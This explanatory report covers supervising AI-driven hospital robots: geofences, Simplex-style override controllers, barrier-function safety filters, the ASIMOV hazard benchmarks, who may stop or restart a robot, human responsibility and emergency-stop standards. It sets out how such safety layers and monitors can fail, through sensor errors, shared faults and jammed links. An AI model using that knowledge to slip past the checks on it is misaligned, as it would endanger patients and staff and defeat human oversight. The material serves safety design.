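The survey also proposes grades from T0 to T5 for how strong a safety claim the evidence supports. Each grade applies only to a specified robot, task and environment, so a good grade in a warehouse would not support a claim that the robot is safe in a hospital ward.

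### Writing and enforcing the operating boundary

If some hazards develop too quickly for a supervisor to intervene, the operating boundary has to keep them rare or harmless. A boundary only works if a machine can check it. A robot can check "no faster than 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person", provided it detects the person, but it cannot check "drive carefully near patients".

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists robot limits that a hospital could also use as a checklist. They cover how much the robot can lift, what its gripper can hold, where it may move, which objects it may handle, what temperatures it tolerates and which loads need two arms. The list also includes combinations of limits, and working rules such as treating anything that has been on the floor as unsterile.

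A geofence is a line on the map that the robot may not cross. The software uses the robot's estimated position to stop it before it reaches the line. If that estimate may be wrong by 0.2 metres, and the robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, the software has to trigger the stop at least 0.45 metres inside the real limit. A geofence drawn exactly along the threshold of an operating theatre would let the robot roll into the doorway.

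Speed and force limits belong in the motor controllers, below the AI model, so that no command from the model can exceed them. Both are necessary, because a force limit restrains an arm pressing a patient against a bed rail but does little about the momentum of a heavy robot that is already moving.

Task limits need a program between the AI model and the robot's functions that rejects whatever is not allowed. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several research systems that do this. Safety Chip checks proposed actions against rules about the order of actions, which might require the robot to close the medicine cabinet before driving away, for example. It blocks violations and prompts the model again. RoboSafe runs generated safety checks on the proposed action and recent history, then blocks the action or requests a new plan. CORE works at a lower level, marking unsafe regions in the camera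 image and filtering the controller's commands accordingly.

A boundary also has to specify where it applies. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose authorisations that each cover one robot, one class of task and one site. Permission to deliver dressings on one ward, for example, would not carry over to a care home that buys the same model. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from Wybe Labs, which developed two of the three layers the paper recommends, but this form of authorisation doesn't depend on the company's products.

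### Simple controllers that overrule complex ones

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will respect a boundary in every situation, but engineers can often prove it for a much simpler controller and let that controller override the model. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture.

A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally drives the robot. The switch continually checks whether the simple controller could keep the robot safe if it took over now, and hands over control when the robot gets close to a state where the simple controller could not. The switch has to act early because a simple controller that takes over ten centimetres from a patient may have no safe option left.

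*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. It gives an example from the nuclear industry, a wheeled robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. A conventional control system drives the robot, while a separate software agent monitors whether it meets its safety properties and takes corrective action if it doesn't. Engineers use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to verify the agent rather than the whole robot. Participants also concluded that safety testing has to demonstrate that the AI and the safety system are independent. A fault in a camera they share could make both fail together.

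Unlike a Simplex switch, a safety filter leaves the AI model in control of the robot and changes each command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it.

Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from any obstacle. If d is the distance to the obstacle, a suitable barrier function is:

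h = d − 0.5

The filter lets h shrink, since otherwise the robot could never approach anything, but it limits the rate of decrease in proportion to h. With a proportionality constant of 1 per second, the maximum rate in metres per second equals h in metres. For a stationary obstacle, h falls exactly as fast as the robot approaches, so this is also the robot's maximum approach speed.

Many times a second, the filter measures d, calculates h and compares the speed the AI model commands with the permitted speed. If the command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest permitted speed. The table below shows what happens when the model keeps commanding 1.0 metres per second.

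| Distance to the obstacle | h | Permitted speed | Speed the robot drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot slows down gradually and never crosses the half-metre line, whatever the AI model commands. It never needs to brake harder than 1 metre per second squared, which is well within the ability of a robot that can stop from 1.0 metre per second in 0.3 seconds. For a heavier robot with weaker brakes, engineers would have to include the braking distance in h.

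A person walking towards the robot makes the problem harder, because her speed also reduces h. At 1.6 metres per second, she uses up the whole allowance when h is 1.6 metres, which is 2.1 metres from the robot. Closer than that, the filter can satisfy the rule only by making the robot reverse. If there is a wall behind the robot, no command satisfies the rule, so the mathematical guarantee no longer holds and the sensible thing is to stop.

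The guarantee also depends on d being correct. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.6 metres, the filter still calculates a distance of 0.6 metres when the robot touches the patient. It therefore permits a speed of 0.1 metres per second, and the robot keeps pushing. If the sensor misses her, the filter calculates h for the wall behind her and lets the robot drive into her at full speed. In the case of the mislabelled patient on the floor, the distance is correct, but the filter enforces only the small clearance meant for laundry.

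The filter doesn't detect a problem in any of these cases. Engineers can reduce the danger by adding the largest plausible sensor error to the clearance, applying the same generous clearance to every object whatever its label, and feeding the filter from a sensor that the AI model doesn't use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate components may still share software, calibration or power supplies, so one fault could make both sensors miss the patient.

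### How well AI models recognise physical danger

A distance filter cannot help with an infusion tube, because the danger depends on what the tube is connected to. Some of the knowledge needed to recognize such hazards would have to come from the AI model. Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV series of tests to measure how much of this knowledge models have.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the original ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. These constraints depend heavily on context. An order to pick up a chainsaw and cut off a table leg may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dining table. They also gave the models written rules of behaviour, called "constitutions",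 in the prompt. The best result was 84.3% agreement with human judgements, so roughly one judgement in six still differed from the human one.

ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues published in September 2025, is closer to what a robot has to do. The first of its three parts has 319 written scenarios drawn from injury reports by American hospital emergency departments, and the model must name the likely injury, judge its severity and predict the effect of a proposed action. The second has 287 generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, in which the model must look for a risk of injury and identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented it. The third has 164 generated images, each paired with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model must point to the objects the robot can safely handle. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

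The large models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the risk remaining afterwards. A robot on a ward gets video, and risk recognition dropped with video input by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

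Models did worst on the physical limits, violating them in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the limit concerned the shape or type of the gripper. No robot moved in the test, so these percentages are not accident rates. The images were also designed to be difficult, each contained at least one forbidden object, and a single point on such an object counted as a violation. Still, the test shows that a limit written into a prompt is a poor substitute for one built into the motor controllers.

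Small models, the ones fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower than large ones. They did better with more computation before answering, and with training. After training on just 200 additional examples, a robotics model violated fewer limits than any of the commercial models, so the weakness looks at least partly fixable.

Newer models have exceeded some of these figures. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April, and TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming* reports that it scored six to ten percentage points higher than Gemini 3.0 Flash on safety tests, including hazard identification from injury reports. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that its successor, released in July, is better at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They found that it halts a humanoid robot when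 a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. These are the company's own results, and the comparison covers other leading models as well as ER 1.6.

The timing results warrant more caution. In ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last useful moment to intervene differed from the human answer by an average of 0.75 seconds. ER 2 has an average error of 0.96 seconds on a different test, in which the model must identify the video frame where a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. The two figures are not comparable, but both are large for preventing collisions. In 0.96 seconds, a robot and a person walking towards each other close a gap of about 2.5 metres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability of its models to stop near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The hospital should treat this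 ability as an additional precaution and keep the laser scanner with its simple protective stop.

ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest test in the series, measures what a model does about danger. According to Google DeepMind, it tests whether an AI agent controlling a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers protective stops, withholds tasks the robot probably can't perform, and asks for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. A robot that scored well would take over several of the supervisor's current duties, but it would also ask for her help more deliberately.

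### What remains for the human

Human supervisors are well suited to resolving ambiguous instructions because there is usually no hurry. For example, a nurse might tell a robot to leave an infusion bag "by the window bed" when there are two beds by the window. The robot can ask the supervisor for help, and if it waits where it blocks nobody, the only harm is the delay. If it guesses wrong, a patient might get the wrong drug. But if the robot sees only one of the two beds, it will not recognize the ambiguity and so will not ask for help.

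People also decide questions of permission. Eide and Holt give the example of a care home resident who says, "Give me my insulin." The robot might be able to fetch and hand over the insulin, but it isn't allowed to give medication, so it should decline politely and alert the nursing staff. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the robot, from permission, which depends on the place, the people and the rules. Software can enforce a rule against handing out insulin, but a person has to decide on the rule and any exceptions.

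The high violation rates in ASIMOV-2.0 came from tasks where models pointed at objects in images under physical limits such as payload and gripper shape. They are not evidence about whether a model understands who may give medicine to whom, so they don't support the claim that models fail this insulin test more than 30% of the time. A hospital would have to test that understanding separately.

The traditional argument for having a human supervisor is that a person can handle situations the designers did not foresee. The time-budget method shows that this is true only when the situation leaves the supervisor enough time to act. Suppose a pipe bursts, and the nurses move six patients into the day room and run an extension cable across the corridor. The robot's map, delivery list and rules are all out of date, but a supervisor who sees this on the cameras has minutes to pause the robot. Other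 unforeseen hazards, such as a shelf that gives way when the robot puts a box on it, develop in half a second, which is too fast for any supervisor. The best protection comes from measures that work even if nobody identified the hazard in advance, such as low speed, limited force and generous clearance.

### Whether better perception makes supervisors unnecessary

Robot makers may reply that the human's share of the work reflects the limits of today's perception and will disappear as perception improves. They have a good case for many of the hazards above. Better recognition would let a robot distinguish a patient from a laundry bag in every corridor at every hour, which no supervisor can do. Supervisors were also never suited to handling the fast hazards. The makers are right if they mean only that people should stop acting as collision sensors.

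Robust perception does not guarantee safe planning, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out. The robot that pulled out the infusion needle had recognised everything around it. A future model may learn how infusion tubes work, but it will still not know other things about a ward. The supervisor is useful in those cases because her mistakes differ from the robot's. A second copy of the same AI model would be a much weaker check because it would probably misunderstand the scene in the same way.

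Permission is an even clearer limit, because it often isn't visible. No camera can show whether a doctor has cancelled a patient's medication or whether a visitor may collect the patient's belongings. The robot could look up the answer in the hospital's records, but only if a member of staff has already made the decision and entered it. A person still decides, but earlier, and it may be a different person from the one supervising the robot. This might reduce the number of people who watch robots, which would be a real saving.

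Better perception will therefore probably leave supervisors with fewer interventions, mostly slow ones that need judgement, but this depends on how the hospital uses the improvement. If the robot recognises people more reliably, the hospital may let it drive faster, and at 2.0 metres per second the supervisor has three seconds instead of six to stop it from driving between the bed and the infusion stand.

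## Deciding who may intervene and who is responsible

A hospital has to decide in advance who may stop or overrule its robot, and a rule such as "staff can intervene at any time" is too vague. A right to intervene has five parts: who holds it, which of the robot's actions it covers, how the holder uses it, what priority it has over other commands, and who may restart the robot afterwards.

The table shows one reasonable allocation for the delivery robot. It follows the principle of least privilege, which gives users and services only the powers their roles require. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends this principle.

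| Holder | Actions covered | Means | Priority | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Stop any movement; refuse anything that involves her body or belongings | Stop button on the robot, saying "stop" | Her stop overrides every command to move | No |
| Nurse | Stop the robot, send it away from a bed, push it aside | Stop button, touch panel that her staff badge unlocks | Above the supervisor on her own ward | Releases the stop after checking around the robot |
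| Bystander | Stop any movement | Stop button | Same as a patient's stop | No |
| Remote supervisor | Stop the robot, start it, move it to a safe position | Console | Above the delivery list, below any stop made on the ward | Starts the robot once a nurse has released the stop |
| Maker | Diagnose faults, update software | Maintenance connection that the hospital opens | None while the robot is working | No |

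Nobody in the table may switch off the protective stop or raise the force limit during operation.

### When commands conflict

If a patient says "stop" while the robot is reaching over the bed to put infusion bags on a shelf, the robot should stop, even if the supervisor sees nothing wrong on her screen and clicks "continue". Stopping by mistake delays the ward by a few minutes, but continuing by mistake may cause the arm to pull on a tube that the cameras cannot see. The supervisor can talk to the patient through the robot's loudspeaker or send a nurse, but she should not be able to overrule the patient remotely.

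If a confused patient says "stop" on every visit and the bags are urgent, a nurse can carry them the last few metres. The patient can stop the arm wherever it is, but she can permanently refuse only what concerns her own body and belongings, so she cannot keep the robot away from the next bed.

The software has to apply this priority whatever order the commands arrive in. If the robot obeyed the latest command, a "continue" that the supervisor clicked before she heard the patient could arrive half a second after the stop and cancel it. One solution is to number every stop and have the robot accept a start command only if it includes the number of the stop it is meant to clear.

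Deciding what should happen when a stranger presses stop is harder if the robot is supporting a person. The delivery robot never does this, but the hospital might also own a robot that lifts patients out of bed. If a visitor sees a patient hanging in its arms, thinks something has gone wrong and presses the red button, cutting the power could drop the patient. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the safest response depends on the task and the robot, and may be to keep supporting the person or to set them down.

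The visitor should still be allowed to press the button, because he may have noticed a strap slipping, but he should not decide how the lift ends. Pressing the button would end the normal task, stop the wheels and call a nurse, while the arms held the patient where she was. The nurse would then decide whether to keep holding the patient or lower her. If the strap is slipping, holding her is the wrong response, and the robot may not detect the slip, so the hospital should allow lifts only with a nurse within reach. Similarly, on some trains the driver can override the brakes after a passenger pulls the emergency handle, so that the train does not stop in a tunnel.

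### Why anyone may stop the robot but few may restart it

Letting anyone press the stop button on a hospital's delivery robot looks clearly better than restricting it to staff, even though some people will press it for no good reason. If 200 people pass the robot each day, one in a hundred presses the button needlessly, and each stop takes three minutes to clear, the hospital loses six minutes of robot time a day. Making the button work only with a staff badge could save those minutes, but then a patient alone in the corridor at night could not stop a robot that was pinning her against the wall.

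The more serious problem with needless stops is probably that staff get used to them. A nurse who has released the button forty times without finding anything wrong may no longer check for a hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording unexpected stops as well as accidents, because they can reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. If half of the presses happen at one corner, the robot may be passing people too closely there, and the hospital should change the route. It should not punish anyone who pressed the button in good faith, because the next person would then hesitate to press it.

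Misuse of the stop button matters more with the lifting robot, because a prank can leave a patient hanging in the air. That is a reason to make the robot respond gently and to keep a nurse nearby. Locking the button would also prevent a visitor who saw the strap slip from stopping the robot.

Restarting a robot takes more knowledge than stopping it. A person can reasonably stop the robot on suspicion alone, but whoever restarts it has to know that the cause is gone and that nobody is in the way. A supervisor may see an empty corridor on the cameras while a nurse kneels out of view beside the robot, freeing a tube from its wheel. Designers therefore usually separate the right to restart from the right to stop. Similarly, each worker on a factory maintenance crew hangs a personal padlock on the machine's power switch, so nobody can turn the machine on until all the padlocks are off.

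In the table, the nurse talks to whoever pressed the button, looks around the robot and releases the stop. The supervisor, who can see the robot's fault messages and its task, then starts it. This arrangement fits EU machinery law, under which releasing an emergency stop must not by itself start the machine. But it takes two people. At night, when one nurse covers two wards, the robot may stand idle for half an hour, so she needs to be able to push it out of a doorway by hand.

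### Checking that a remote command is genuine

A stop button on the robot needs no password, because only someone standing at the robot can press it. A command that arrives over the network could come from anyone, so the robot has to check who sent it, whether somebody altered it and whether it is a repeat of an old command.

In one common method, the console and the robot share a secret key. The console adds the robot's identity and a running number to each command, and calculates a short code from the whole message and the key. The robot repeats the calculation. If the two codes differ, either the sender did not have the key or somebody changed the message on the way. The robot rejects a command if its running number is no higher than the last one, because somebody may have recorded an old "start" command and sent it again.

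The supervisor should log in at the start of her shift so she never has to type a password while the robot is rolling towards a patient. The console's key identifies only the console that sent a command, not the person using it, so the console has to lock when she leaves. The manufacturer's connection needs a separate key that allows diagnosis but not movement.

Authentication cannot prevent an attacker from halting the robot. A well-designed robot stops when it loses its connection, so anyone who jams the radio link can stop it. This is a nuisance with the delivery robot, but with the lifting robot it is another reason to have a fallback action that keeps the patient safe.

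### Tracking and tracing

A person can have all the right powers and still not be in control. Philosophers discuss this problem as "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. They want to avoid responsibility gaps, which are cases of harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to make these conditions usable for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

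A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change how the system behaves. If the delivery robot beeps as loudly at three in the morning as at noon, it does not track patients' need for sleep, even if it never touches anyone.

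*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, applies the tracking condition to cars that a person or a computer can drive. As Baum and colleagues explain, the paper distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as the reason to brake now, from remote ones, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to the close reasons and still fail to track the remote ones. Similarly, a hospital robot could steer around every chair and deliver its dressings on time, yet interrupt a family saying goodbye to a dying relative.

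The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. If a patient says "stop" and the supervisor says "continue", both have reasons, but the robot cannot act on both. The hospital decides whose reasons the robot will track when it fills in the priority column of the table.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system properly understands it, both technically and morally. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer knows the robot mistakes slumped patients for laundry, but assumes a supervisor will catch the error. The supervisor knows people will hold her responsible, but nobody has told her about this error. Neither person has both kinds of understanding, so the system fails the condition even though both acted in good faith.

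Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from the two conditions. For the delivery robot, each suggests a check.

| Property | A check the hospital could make |
|---|---|
| People have defined where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can | Try to send the robot into a room it could enter but should not, such as the dying patient's |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | Pause a simulation and ask the supervisor what the robot will do next and who is in control |
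| A person's responsibility does not exceed her authority, and her authority does not exceed her ability | Compare the time budget for each hazard assigned to her with her measured reaction time |
| Records link the system's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | Pick a past movement at random and see whether an investigator can find out who made the decisions behind it |

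The third property is probably the most useful because it excludes a common arrangement in which people have final authority but lack the ability to use it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that such authority is not enough, and they count time as part of ability. A supervisor with a stop button but only half a second to press it has authority without ability, so on this view she should not bear the responsibility.

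### Hard to measure, easy to claim

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and its supporters partly agree. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers could apply it more easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundary will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and much of what matters can't be quantified.

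Asking people whether they feel in control does not solve the problem. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers use a partly automated car in a simulator. In each of eight automated trials, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. Afterwards, drivers rated how in control and responsible they had felt, and how well the car had understood their intentions. The researchers found only one of the 15 links they had predicted between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood.

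Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, contrary to the prediction. With 15 tests, one such result could easily be due to chance, and George and colleagues treat the study as preliminary because all the drivers were young and from one university's community. A small sample can also miss real links. Even so, a hospital should not accept a supervisor's statement that she feels in control as evidence that she is.

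Combining several measures seems more promising. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* proposes scoring traceability during and after simulated missions, measuring how well people understand the situation, and interviewing them about the reasons for the outcome. The proposal came from a focus group, so it still needs testing with real teams.

The other objection is that an organisation can meet the conditions only on paper. A hospital can write down a moral boundary, train the supervisor for an hour, have her sign that she understands the robot and log every click she makes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review, favours letting people prove after a failure that they had fulfilled their reasonable control obligations. This would protect a careful supervisor, but it would also give managers a reason to collect signatures. Measured reaction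 times and randomly chosen log entries are harder to fake than signatures.

A calculation can also show that an operator's control is only nominal. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies a model of how much an operator contributes to a result. In its control-room example, the alert system is so much better than the operator at detecting faults that a rational operator should always follow it. Her causal responsibility is then zero, although she presses every button herself. A supervisor who approves all of a robot's proposals because it is usually right may also have no causal responsibility for the outcome.

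### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the supervisor anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. Managers had known about clogged filters for weeks but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse and objects only to treating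 their actions in isolation.

Her evidence consists of a few cases and mostly concerns American press coverage, but experiments suggest a similar bias. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants judged crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine, and blamed the machine less than the human when both had made a mistake. People may be blamed even when they have no control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) also notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

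Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technician could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had established the cause before the press reported it.

### Which design and contract choices protect the supervisor

Suppose the delivery robot comes around a corner and hits a patient sitting on the floor. She appeared on camera 1.5 seconds before the collision, but even an attentive supervisor needs 1.8 seconds to stop the robot.

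Giving the supervisor "final authority" would expose her to more blame. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have upheld this even though computers now do much of the flying. A contract in which the hospital promises the maker constant monitoring has a similar effect, because the robot's recognition error is then treated as the supervisor's failure to monitor it.

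Testing the robot by itself does not help either. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can then be considered to have failed. The hospital should instead buy the robot only if the robot and a typical supervisor pass a test together, which could reveal the problem at the corner before a patient is hurt.

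A synchronised log would protect the supervisor by showing that she had 1.5 seconds to respond, but only if she can use it. The EU's recording rule gives the data only to authorities, so the hospital needs a contractual right to the log and should extend that right to its supervisors.

The contract should also list the hazards and say who is responsible for each. The supervisor would be responsible only for hazards that leave her enough time to intervene. The manufacturer would be responsible for recognition errors, and the hospital for where it lets the robot drive. An injured patient is not a party to the contract and may still be able to sue the supervisor. The hospital should therefore promise to pay her legal costs and any damages unless she was grossly careless.

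Baum and colleagues argue that shifting responsibility in this way is morally justified because whoever sets a system's rules in advance must answer for the results, even if they are not at fault, since they had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. They wrote about software agents, such as one that handles a manager's email, but the argument seems to apply to the hospital manager who approved the route around the corner.

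None of these measures controls how the press covers an accident. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief publicly suggested that the backup driver might face charges. Federal investigators had not yet described the software failures. A hospital can at least quickly publish the timeline from the log.

The same log can be used as evidence against the supervisor. If the robot took six seconds to reach the gap between a bed and an infusion stand, and she spent that time on her phone, she should be held responsible. The hospital should be held responsible if she was helping one of the eleven other robots on her screen.

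## Designing the stop

A stop button can bring a robot to rest in several ways, and a poor choice can cause a robot to drop a patient or a humanoid to fall onto a nurse. Engineers have to choose the method before the robot is deployed, separately for each kind of stop and sometimes for each moment of a task.

### What happens to the motors

*Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016), an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the motor power.

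In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately cuts power to its motors, and brakes or friction bring it to rest. The *Glossary* from robot-arm maker Universal Robots describes this as an uncontrolled stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its planned path. If the hospital robot is guiding an infusion bag past a bed rail, its shoulder might stop before its elbow and swing the bag into the rail.

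In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power and slow the machine along its planned path. The machine cuts the power once it stands still. In case the braking fails, designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set time, such as half a second, even if the machine is still moving.

A category 2 stop begins the same way, but the power stays on. The motors hold the machine in place while the safety system checks that it does not move.

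| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power while slowing | Off | On | On |
| Motion while slowing | May leave the planned path | Follows the planned path | Follows the planned path |
| Motor power at standstill | Off | Off | On |
| Main weakness | A load may swing | The motors and their controller have to work until the robot has stopped | A fault can set the robot moving again |

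A robot arm without power sinks under its own weight unless something holds it. *Stop Categories*, a blog post on machine safety, suggests a mechanical brake for such parts. These arms commonly have brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so the brakes close when the power fails.

### Emergency, protective and ordinary stops

The stop category doesn't show who or what triggered a stop, or why. An ordinary stop is part of normal work, as when the robot reaches a shelf or the supervisor pauses it. The robot's safety system triggers a protective stop, after which the robot may be allowed to drive on by itself once the person in its way has passed. A person triggers an emergency stop, which holds until somebody deliberately resets it. The emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), also requires instructions telling users to inspect the machine before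 resetting it.

An ordinary stop can belong to any category. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a machine that needs category 2 because its hydraulic oil has to keep circulating while it stands still. The choice of category for a protective stop depends on the cause. Universal Robots' arms make a category 0 stop if they exceed a safety limit or detect a fault in their safety system. A robot that is only waiting for a nurse to walk past could use category 2.

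ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, as Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* explains. The choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine. The emergency stop must also override every other function in every operating mode, according to IEC 60204-1, as quoted in a manual from the motor maker JVL.

Category 2 is excluded because it leaves the motors powered after the robot stops. Someone may press the button because the software is malfunctioning, then reach into the gripper to free a patient's sleeve. With the motors still powered, only working sensors and software would keep the gripper from closing on her hand, whereas no software fault can close it once the power is cut.

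IEC 60204-1 makes an exception for machines on which cutting the power would create additional risks. Such a machine may make a controlled stop and keep its motors powered (a category 2 stop), provided that it monitors the standstill. Summaries often omit this exception. The equipment maker Eaton, for example, warns without qualification against using category 2 in dangerous situations. In *Safety Standard For Grippers in Robotics*, a contributor to an engineers' forum describes the practice better, explaining that the standards discourage category 2 after an emergency stop but that it is appropriate if the designer can justify why neither category 0 nor category 1 will do.

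The exception suits a sitting humanoid better than a standing one. The standard expects the machine to cut the power safely if the monitoring detects that it is no longer stationary, and a standing humanoid that has begun to sway cannot do that.

### From the button to the brake

According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, an emergency stop button must latch and must have "direct opening action". Direct opening action means that when a nurse presses the red button on the hospital robot, her hand forces the electrical contacts apart through a rigid mechanism, even if they have stuck together.

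The open contacts interrupt the current in two separate circuits. A small computer called the safety controller detects the interruption, signals the motors to brake, and then cuts their power. The springs close the brakes. A severed cable also interrupts the current, so it has the same effect as pressing the button.

The AI model should have no part in stopping the robot. It should receive a message that the robot has stopped, so that it doesn't plan as if the robot were still moving, but it must not be able to delay or cancel the stop. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a separate controller that the company added to Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, to step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision.

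The second circuit is there in case the first one fails. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, uses "Category 3" for designs in which no single fault can disable the safety function. (These categories are unrelated to stop categories, and Universal Robots warns readers not to confuse them.) If one circuit fails and nobody notices, a second fault months later would disable the button. Atlas Copco's *Emergency Stop*, a manual for an industrial tool controller, describes a Category 3 design that runs a self-diagnosis at every start.

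ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. ISO 10218 typically requires level d for the most critical safety functions of industrial robots, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 6,000 hours a year would have between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures a year. Such a failure disables the stop, but people get hurt only if they need it before anyone finds the fault.

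### Stopping over a radio link

A remote supervisor's stop command may not reach the robot if it is in a lift or behind a thick wall. Designers therefore have the console send a short signal many times a second for as long as the robot is allowed to move, and the robot stops if the signal fails to arrive. Pressing the stop button, a flat battery and a broken link all interrupt the signal and so stop the robot.

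The designer has to decide how many signals in a row must go missing before the robot stops. Suppose the console sends 20 signals a second and the link loses 1% of them at random. A robot that stops after two missing signals in a row will stop needlessly about seven times an hour. If it waits for four, it will do so about once in 1,400 hours, and at 1.0 metre per second it will travel only 10 centimetres further in the extra tenth of a second. Real losses come in clusters, so the hospital should measure the link along the whole route before choosing.

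A robot also needs a safe way to stop when it loses the signal. Agility Robotics admits that Digit once lacked one, as the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication failed, the robot fell over, which created a new danger. It later moved the controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop that also works without a connection. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

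### When stopping does harm

If a kitchen robot freezes while pouring hot soup, the soup keeps pouring. If its gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power will also drop the pot. A spring-closed gripper would hold the pot without power, but it could also trap a finger, so it needs a manual release.

Spring-closed brakes would let the hospital's lifting robot keep holding a patient without power, but a nurse would then need a manual release to lower her. Prather and Keller note that helping an elderly person out of bed is outside the current standard for collaborative robots.

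With a two-legged robot, the danger is the machine's own weight. The energy that a fall can release is the mass times the acceleration of gravity times the height of the centre of mass. For an 80 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres:

E = m × g × h = 80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 700 J

A 150 kg wheeled robot driving at 1.0 metre per second has 75 J of kinetic energy, about a ninth of the energy in the fall. At most 700 J could reach a person underneath, because the floor and the robot's own structure absorb part of the energy and the centre of mass ends up slightly above the floor.

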